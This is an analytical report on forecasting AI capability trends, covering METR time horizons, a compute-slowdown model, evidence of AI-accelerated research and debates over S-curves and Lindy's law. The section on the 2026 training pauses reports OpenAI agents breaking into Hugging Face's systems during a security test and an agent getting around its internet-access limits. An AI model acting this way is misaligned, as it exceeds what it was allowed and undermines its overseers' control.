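| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused the old values for the oldest models instead of testing them again. In the other rows, the new tasks made early models look weaker and recent ones stronger. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two columns describe slightly different trends.

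Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both results come from the November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks.

These figures allow a rough test of the old trend. GPT-6 Astra came out about 13 months after GPT-5. With a doubling time of seven months, 214 minutes would have grown to about 13 hours by then. A work week is about 40 hours, or about three times as long. The comparison is imperfect because METR used different tasks for the two models, but the new tasks would have to be much easier than old tasks of the same length to explain a threefold difference.

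### The conditions behind the line

Companies spend money on computing power and researchers. The researchers use some of the computing power for experiments, which lead to better training methods. Companies combine those methods with data and more computing power to train a model. METR then tests the model on a suite of tasks and uses the time humans take on those tasks to express its performance in minutes. The generating conditions of the trend line are therefore spending, computing power, research effort, training methods, data and the task suite. A change in any of the six can bend the line, although the task suite affects only the measurement.

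Several of these conditions have changed since 2024. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue means more money for compute. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

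The kind of data that matters has also changed. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so developers need tasks whose results they can check. According to Newsroom America, this works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and poorly for work such as choosing a new research direction. A program can also score METR's original tasks, so the training method that companies expanded most in these years suits the tasks METR uses to measure progress.

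### A model in which the horizon follows compute

If growth in compute slows, as many analysts expect it to before 2030, the trend line should presumably slow as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out by how much. Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C).

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used to train the model. A is a multiplier for the quality of the training methods, so if A is 3, each operation achieves as much as three did before. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how quickly the methods improve:

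dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. (This β has nothing to do with the earlier ones.)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This fraction rises when methods lag behind the experiments, which speeds up progress, and falls when methods get ahead, which slows it down. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that it gets halfway to that rate within months.

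Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when A × C rises by 1%. The growth rate of the horizon is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

So far in the argument, γ could change as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out with two "stylised facts", or simplified summaries of data. The time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did the total compute that companies used for research and training. If both growth rates are constant, γ must be constant too, which makes F a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

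The researchers estimate γ at about 0.454, so doubling A × C lengthens the horizon by about 37%. Doubling the horizon requires about 4.6 times as much A × C.

Compute and horizon both grew exponentially, but so did many other things in those years, so the two straight lines alone would not support a causal conclusion. Haavelmo made the same point about quantities that all change smoothly with time. The causal claim comes from the two equations, and Whitfill and colleagues chose the second partly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

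### The check on Llama and Qwen

The model's relationship between compute and horizon can be examined separately from changes over time. Developers often release several sizes of an AI model at once, trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Because A is constant within a family, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

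They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's from other benchmarks. The resulting 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted a single slope to all the data but allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906).

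The horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for their size. To allow for this, the researchers used Hoffmann's formula to find the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. With those figures, R² rose to 0.949. A more flexible curve, in which each further increase in compute helps less, reached 0.972, so some of the levelling off may be real.

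The check comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because compute changes while the training methods stay fixed. It supports the first equation but does not test the second, since nobody improved the methods within a family. Whitfill and colleagues point out that other models could predict the same straight line and do not consider the evidence decisive.

### How much a compute slowdown would delay

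Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to a month of work, 167 hours, would require a roughly 47-fold increase, or 5.5 doublings.

| Assumption from August 2025 onwards | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as before | 7 months | 39 months | November 2028 |
| Compute growth halves | 14 months | 78 months | February 2032 |

A later slowdown delays long tasks more than short ones, because more of the growth needed to reach them takes place after the slowdown. If compute growth halved after one year instead of at once, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week about 12 months late and the 167-hour month about 27 months late.

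Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. If each increase in compute also helps less than the last, the delays get longer, and the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

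These forecasts assume that training and experiments keep roughly constant shares of total compute and that γ stays near its past value. Their most important assumption is that compute limits the improvement of training methods, so that neither more human researchers nor AI systems doing research could speed it up much. The model therefore excludes a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips.

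In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues partly relaxed the last assumption by letting human researchers contribute as well. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example above, the doubling time would become 12.7 months and the goal would be reached after about 71 months. They did not include AI systems as researchers, an omission that became much more important in 2026.

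### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Five months after the compute model appeared, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cast doubt on its first stylised fact. The study covered four measures of ability:

- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of problems;
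- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted results they had not been fitted to. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For METR's data, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more release and repeated the process until the data ran out.

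Progress on the first three measures sped up compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The best predictor overall was a pair of lines, one for *reasoning models* and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies began releasing them in 2024. They started with a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

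Epoch AI cautioned that the study does not establish a precise rate, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each individual measure. "Reasoning" also refers to several changes that came within months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use more computing power while answering. The data cannot separate the effects of these changes, because nobody trained the same models with only one of them.

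WeirdML, the exception where progress did not accelerate, gives the explanation some support. Its models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If that is right, progress sped up where companies applied the new training and continued at its old pace elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

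The method also tests only short forecasts. A curve that predicts six months well may still be far off after five years.

### Whether compute grew faster at the same time

Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. That proportionality could still hold given Epoch AI's finding if compute growth had sped up by the same factor as horizon growth. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. Compute for research and training would therefore have had to go from roughly tripling each year to growing tenfold.

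Most of the evidence is against such a jump in training compute. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributed that year's gains in mathematics and science largely to reasoning models rather than larger training runs. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the acceleration there "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

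But the model uses total compute, including compute for experiments, and outsiders know much less about that part. Rapid revenue growth would have allowed companies to buy more of it. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If most of that spending went on experiments, compute could have contributed more than the figures for training runs suggest.

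Companies may also have used their compute differently. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by about 5.5. A company could therefore expand the new method quickly at first without much change in its overall compute, but not for long. If this happened, the steeper slope is temporary.

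The claim that one constant links compute to horizon under all training methods now looks doubtful. That constant averaged over a period in which the methods changed, much as the first scaling rule for language models reflected the settings of one team's experiments. The Llama and Qwen results still support the narrower claim that more compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same. A compute slowdown would therefore probably slow the trend, but a forecaster can no longer assume that it would slow from a seven-month doubling time, or by exactly half.

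### AI systems as research labour

Sarma and colleagues had called AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. They expected outsiders to find it very hard to estimate this effect from indirect signs. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI both published evidence from inside the companies.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which included three unreleased models. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi quotes METR's broader judgment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor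 of 1.3 or 3.

Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its research caused about 80% of the speed-up. New hires, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. AI systems mostly helped human researchers and rarely made progress on their own.

The compute model's appendix shows how much this could matter. With its estimates, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to

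1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of research labour.

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and research labour grows 1.6-fold, the rate at which OpenAI's staff grew. If AI systems then made the effective labour force grow tenfold a year, the horizon would grow about 55% faster even if compute growth stayed the same, and a seven-month doubling time would fall to about four and a half months. This assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If every new idea needs a large training run to test it, a shortage of chips would keep additional AI researchers from speeding up progress much.

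Readers cannot check METR's 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used it to remove most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but feared that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

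The size of the acceleration has other possible explanations. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals, which would make Anthropic's trend line steeper but not the one for the best models across all companies.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are a poor guide to AI progress. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Yet METR estimated that progress had only doubled. Faster coding helps less when researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

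OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at actual research work. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

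By this measure, OpenAI's agents reach 50% success on tasks of a few hours at most, whereas METR's new figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a week. Some of the difference probably arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. Real research tasks are also often vague. Even after adjusting for that, Naam found that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, without that adjustment, the figure was about nine minutes. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

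These results are consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, since help with many short tasks can speed up research even when agents cannot finish long ones. But the results make it risky to use the time-horizon trend to predict when AI systems will take over research.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press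 Trust of India. OpenAI also abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

This was a new kind of change for the trend line. The companies had compute, money and researchers available but chose not to use some of them for training. A forecaster who tracked only chips and spending would have missed it.

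The pauses probably had too small an effect to show on METR's chart. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave the horizon about 8% shorter, or 37 hours instead of 40. A three-month stop would leave it at about 22 hours. Even that difference would be too small to detect with a single measurement as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The pauses also covered only some kinds of training, and researchers could continue other work.

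A cancelled release, by contrast, leaves a gap in METR's public trend line, which uses release dates. GPT-6.1 Astra is missing from it even though OpenAI had already built the model. Anthropic's internal record shows how far training can get ahead of releases. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training its three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October, the same months in which the pauses took place and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

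Public scores from the autumn show no sign of a slowdown. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. In *AI #196*, thezvi notes that OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November. But developers start work on a model months before they release it, so decisions made in August or September may have had little effect on models released in November.

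Because of the pauses, people also moved to other work. At OpenAI, researchers' documented time on safety rose by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the Hugging Face incident. If this shift continues, it could slow capability growth more than a short stop in training would, but by December 2026 nobody had measured such an effect.

OpenAI has since published figures on how the *perplexity* of its models improved during pretraining, the initial phase in which they learn to predict text, and has proposed using these figures to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.565 corresponds to a perplexity of 13. Perplexity is more precise than a time horizon and would quickly reveal a slowdown in pretraining, but it would not have revealed the August pause, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

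## The dispute over whether AI trends need a mechanism, 2008 to 2026

METR's old trend line predicts that AI will reach a time horizon of one month in 2029, while the compute model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker predicts 2033. The trend line only extrapolates past results, while the model is based on an account of what caused them. Forecasters still disagree about which approach deserves more trust. Two bloggers had much the same argument in 2008, before anyone had measured time horizons.

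### Hanson and Yudkowsky on past jumps in growth

In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson published *Outside View of Singularity* on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post relies on a distinction between the *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, including its plans and obstacles, and the *outside view*, a forecast based on how a class of similar cases turned out.

Hanson used "singularity" to mean a sudden change to a much faster rate of growth. He counted perhaps four in history: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes his projection for the next one. If it resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, would double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three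 months.) Hanson also expected the gains to spread fairly widely, as they had after farming and industry, so he thought it unlikely that an AI built in someone's basement would take over the world.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, called this reasoning from surface similarity. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he argued that two things can share one property without sharing any other. He set out his alternative in *The Weak Inside View*, which appears in the collected Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. He accepted that precise forecasts from causes usually fail when people don't understand the causes well. But he thought that past statistics also fail when the causes change drastically, and that a forecaster should then identify the biggest changes and describe their consequences without numbers.

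The outside view also requires someone to choose the class of similar cases. In a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a commenter who had classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which allegedly had a success rate of 0%. Hanson had classed it with farming and industry and reached a very different forecast. Yudkowsky called such exchanges "reference class tennis". Hanson answered a similar complaint from one of his readers by saying that forecasters should gather as much relevant data as possible and let statistical analysis show which of it they can ignore.

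Hanson also denied, in a reply under Yudkowsky's post, that he had ignored causes. He said he had interpreted the historical pattern through deeper causes, but more abstract ones than Yudkowsky recognised. Both men therefore used causes but disagreed about how much detail a forecast needs.

Yudkowsky's demand for detail made him too skeptical of neural networks. In the same post, he called it "science by voodoo doll" to build a neural network and expect it to think, unless it resembled a human brain as closely as human brains resemble one another. A later reader quoted the passage and said it had aged poorly. Language models are neural networks, and their developers built them without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. This shows that someone who waits for a mechanism can miss a trend, though it doesn't confirm Hanson's projection, since the world economy still takes years to double.

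### An S-curve with its turning point already in the past

METR had set aside the logistic curve, or S-curve, partly because its own fit put the turning point, where the curve stops getting steeper, far in the future. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and got a turning point of 6 June 2025 (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). If their curve was right, the rapid gains had already begun to slow, a forecast that later models soon tested.

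The S-curve also fitted the data better than METR's exponential. The table shows each curve's average squared error, in minutes squared, and its square root, which indicates the typical size of an error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
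| Two-part model with flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

This comparison favours the simple S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose its three constants to minimise the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted its two constants to the logarithms of the horizons, so that an error of a factor of two counts equally for weak and strong models. When the error is measured in minutes, the last few models account for almost all of it. Putting GPT-4's horizon at zero instead of about four minutes would raise the average squared error by only about 1, while putting a 160-minute model at 320 minutes would raise it by about 1,700.

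Ge and colleagues knew that data alone could not decide between a plateau and continued growth, so they added a mechanism. They suggested that two technologies had driven progress. Base models had improved as developers added data and parameters, until the cost became prohibitive. Companies then began training models to reason step by step, and this new technology kept the overall trend going. In their equation the time horizon h is

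h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r),

where b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. When b and r each follow an S-curve, the best fit puts the turning point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

The two parts multiply each other, so a series of fading technologies can look like one exponential. Suppose three technologies multiply one another's effects, and each at first doubles its contribution every year. Together they improve results eightfold a year. The improvement drops to fourfold a year when the first levels off and to twofold when the second does, and it stops when the third does. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of identical S-curves whose turning points are evenly spaced and far enough apart. The product grows exponentially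 before the first turning point, then more and more slowly until the last, when it has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling.

The theorem assumes that every technology is present from the start. If a new one arrives each time an old one fades, growth can continue at a steady pace. Ge and colleagues therefore concluded that exponential growth would end unless new breakthroughs kept arriving, and they left experts to judge whether to expect them. They called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have refuted METR. They also said that nobody had validated multiplying the two parts, and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

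### How the forecast fared

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) claims that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". This conclusion was premature, because METR still had to measure the new models' time horizons.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling can hardly be more than twice that, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5's figure rose by 55% when METR enlarged its set of tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about seven hours. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, though the confidence interval began at 5 hours, so this result alone was not decisive. METR later put Claude Mythos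 Preview at 16 hours or more, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week. A plateau at seven hours is no longer credible, even allowing for another change in METR's tasks.

METR's January table already gave reason for caution. It listed a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the last model on the preprint's list. The data included so few recent models that one more could have moved the turning point considerably.

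The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast is nearly the same as that of METR's exponential until about July 2026, only two months before GPT-6 Astra came out. Both forecasts were too low by then, METR's seven-month line by a factor of about three. The mechanism had not produced a noticeably better forecast than the line it was meant to explain.

I think the mechanism failed because of how Ge and colleagues estimated it. They had good reason to separate reasoning models from the rest, and Epoch AI's best predictor also did so, but with straight lines. Ge and colleagues had no independent evidence of how much further reasoning could improve, so they inferred its limit from the same time horizons they wanted to forecast. The owner of the cistern can measure the distance to the overflow pipe. If he instead inferred the pipe's height from the speed of the rising water, including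 the pipe in his forecast would not improve it.

Growth in 2026 did not refute the claim that continued growth requires breakthroughs, because companies were also expanding reinforcement learning and using AI systems in their own research, and either might count as the new technology that the theory requires. This makes the claim hard to test. Unless someone says beforehand what counts as a breakthrough, a supporter can credit any further growth to one.

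### The record of forecasts that expected a slowdown

Scott Alexander uses the S-curve preprint as his main example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential must end, but he objects to assuming it will end just when someone is analysing it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it didn't.

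These examples show that people can predict a slowdown too early, but Alexander picked them because the forecasts failed. Estimating how often people make this mistake would also require counting the correct forecasts of a slowdown and the exponentials that people extended for too long. Alexander mentions one trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose as aircraft moved from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, then stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation of engines.

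The history of airspeed also gives a causal reason to trust a trend line. An engineer who knew only propellers could have explained correctly why they would reach a limit, and still have been wrong to expect aircraft to stop getting faster. People can usually see how a trend's current driver might run out more easily than they can imagine its replacement. A more general cause may outlast each driver, such as a strong incentive to fly faster or build better AI, which keeps many people looking for the next method. A forecaster who studies each driver closely may then be too pessimistic, and do worse than one who extends the line without knowing why it continues.

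But incentives do not guarantee that a replacement will arrive on time. A series of S-curves forms a steady line only if each new curve takes over as the last one flattens, and the argument provides no basis for predicting how long the gaps will be.

In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, who works at METR and helped to build the compute model, says that most people are suspicious of straight lines at first and change their minds only after the lines have predicted AI progress better than they did. He also starts by assuming that AI systems improve at a similar pace in many kinds of work, even where they are currently much less capable. In a METR study of several fields, for example, they were far worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen than at programming, but improved at a similar pace in both.

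Becker presents this mainly as an illustration, not as proof, and there is evidence that it won't work everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian point out that in METR's tests of video understanding, how long a task took people poorly predicted whether AI systems succeeded, and that in 2026 Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of office and other economically useful work. In such fields a time horizon may have no clear meaning, so a steady rise in it would not establish much.

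He now thinks his own compute model, which might seem to conflict with his trust in trend lines, may underestimate progress. His reasons are that some improvements in training methods may not need more compute and that AI systems may add a great deal of research labour. He expects AI to pass remarkable milestones before a compute slowdown matters. He still starts the discussion from the straight line, so anyone who expects a departure from it has to explain what will cause it.

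### Lindy's law

Alexander agrees that a full understanding of the process gives the best forecast. Epidemiologists can predict when an epidemic will slow down because they can estimate how fast the disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are still susceptible. For someone who has no such understanding, he recommends *Lindy's law*, according to which a process will typically go on for about as long as it has gone on already. If a trend has lasted T years, a common version of the rule gives the chance that it will last at least t more as

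T / (T + t).

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, so in 2026 it had lasted seven years. That gives it an even chance of lasting another seven and a 22% chance of ending within two, since its chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, or about 78%.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander himself says that the clock should start when the trend last changed shape. METR's trend steepened around 2024, so it has lasted about two years, which raises the chance of another change within the next two years to 50%. Counting from GPT-2 gives a very different forecast from counting from the first reasoning models, even with the same chart. The rule does not give the direction of the change, so it could be another acceleration.

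Mill would probably have accepted the cautious part of this rule. But his bedridden man near Niagara could make a better prediction if he learned what caused the sound, and Lindy's law cannot take that information into account.

Alexander concludes that anyone who denies that AI will reach some alarming level has to provide a model of the process or explain why Lindy's law is the wrong default. That demand is fair to someone who confidently predicts a plateau, but less fair to someone who merely doubts that the trend will last another ten years, because even under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has only a 41% chance of doing so.

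### What the line leaves out

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, many people on social media reacted with alarm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart does not show how developers achieved the gains. He thought much of the recent improvement had come from tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. If he is right, the trend depends on how much more these tools can add, and they work best where a computer can verify the answer.

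Marcus also compared the reaction to what he calls the trillion-pound baby fallacy. A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it won't keep doubling at that rate. If it did, a baby weighing 7.5 pounds at birth would reach a trillion pounds at about age twelve.

The comparison to a baby is funny because everyone knows how large adults are. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI, so people cannot look up where its growth stops. Under Lindy's law, someone who knew nothing about babies and saw one double its weight in four months would give the trend an even chance of lasting four more months, so they would not expect an enormous child. The fallacy is a warning against extending an exponential far beyond its record, and it applies much less to a forecast for next year.

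Marcus lists several things that could slow AI down: shortages of energy or chips, limits to what companies can gain by training for particular tests, problems that formal checking cannot handle, and some kinds of reasoning that may be beyond present methods. Each is plausible, but he gives no dates or quantities, and anyone could have written a similar list at almost any point since 2019. Such a list doesn't justify forecasting a slowdown next year, though people can use it to decide where to look for one.

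People who only extend the trend line, by contrast, have made good short-term forecasts but have nothing to check between one data point and the next. If the trend broke, they would learn of it only from disappointing test results, perhaps several models later, and even then they could not tell whether the break was temporary. They also cannot tell whether the trend should hold in medicine or robotics.

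### A small amount of mechanism

A very simple account of long tasks already answers some of these questions. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and an AI system fails at each step with probability λ. Its chance of completing the whole task is

(1 − λ)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 2% per step, the chance of completing a task falls to one half at about 34 steps, compared with about 69 steps at a rate of 1%. Halving the failure rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task that the system can complete half the time. If longer tasks simply have more steps, an exponentially growing time horizon means that the failure rate per step is shrinking exponentially. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues that makes the related point that even diminishing gains in single-step accuracy can add up to exponential growth in the length of tasks a system can complete.

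This account bears on another of Marcus's objections, that succeeding half the time is a low bar. If λ is the same for every step, the task length at which a system succeeds 99% of the time is always about one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, which supports Marcus's view that such a system is far from reliable. But both horizons would double at the same pace, so a stricter standard would lower the trend line without changing its slope.

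The account is too simple, because it implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR found it to be a quarter to a sixth. One likely reason is that steps and tasks differ in difficulty, so some short tasks are hard for a system and some long ones are easy. The 14-minute figure is not reliable until someone has measured it.

A reasonable guess is that the failure rate shrinks because models practice on similar steps, either in existing text or in tasks that developers create for reinforcement learning. Someone who accepts this explanation can track how much practice material companies produce in each field and what it costs. If the guess is right, progress should slow once companies can no longer expand this practice faster than their total compute. Progress in programming should also carry over only partly to fields such as robotics, where practice is slow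 and expensive.

Chip-making offers a similar improvement on a bare trend. Moore's law is a trend by date, whereas *Wright's law* links a product's cost to the total amount ever made. Each doubling of that total lowers the cost by about the same fraction. Suppose that fraction is 20%. If total output doubles every year, the cost falls by 20% a year, and a chart by date shows a steady trend. If total output then takes two years to double, the cost falls by only about 11% a year, although the link between output and cost has not changed. Wright's law does not explain how workers and engineers learn to make things more cheaply, but forecasters can use it to adjust their predictions when production slows.

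A supporter of straight-line forecasts can reply that the two-part model also had a sensible mechanism and did worse than expected. The comparison shows that analysts should look for a mechanism whose quantities they can measure without using the trend they want to forecast. They can count output or practice tasks this way, but Ge and colleagues could not count how much reasoning was left to gain.

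### Choosing what to count

Both sides usually take the vertical axis of the chart for granted. This is risky because, in METR's data, difficulty for AI systems rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time except for a flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes.

Such a flat stretch distorts a trend. Suppose AI ability rises by one point every month, and a task that takes people twice as long is normally five points harder. The time horizon then doubles every five months. In a flat stretch, where a task that takes twice as long is only one point harder, the horizon doubles every month, although the models' ability is growing no faster than before.

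In METR's data this mostly affected models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system directly from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published values almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of human time.

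Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than those in the present range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. If it rises more slowly for tasks of several weeks, the horizon could rise sharply even if AI progress doesn't speed up. If it rises more steeply, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. So even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute companies would buy could be wrong about the trend line.

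The shape of progress also depends on the measure. METR's horizon has grown exponentially in minutes, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year since 2024. Marcus notes that Mythos, which caused so much alarm on METR's chart, was not far above the earlier trend on Epoch's index. The two measures differ less than they seem to, because the logarithm of the time horizon also rises in roughly a straight line. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later, the horizon rose from 320 minutes to about 720, a little more than one doubling. Someone who takes minutes literally as a measure of ability would have to conclude, oddly, that this gain of 400 minutes was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

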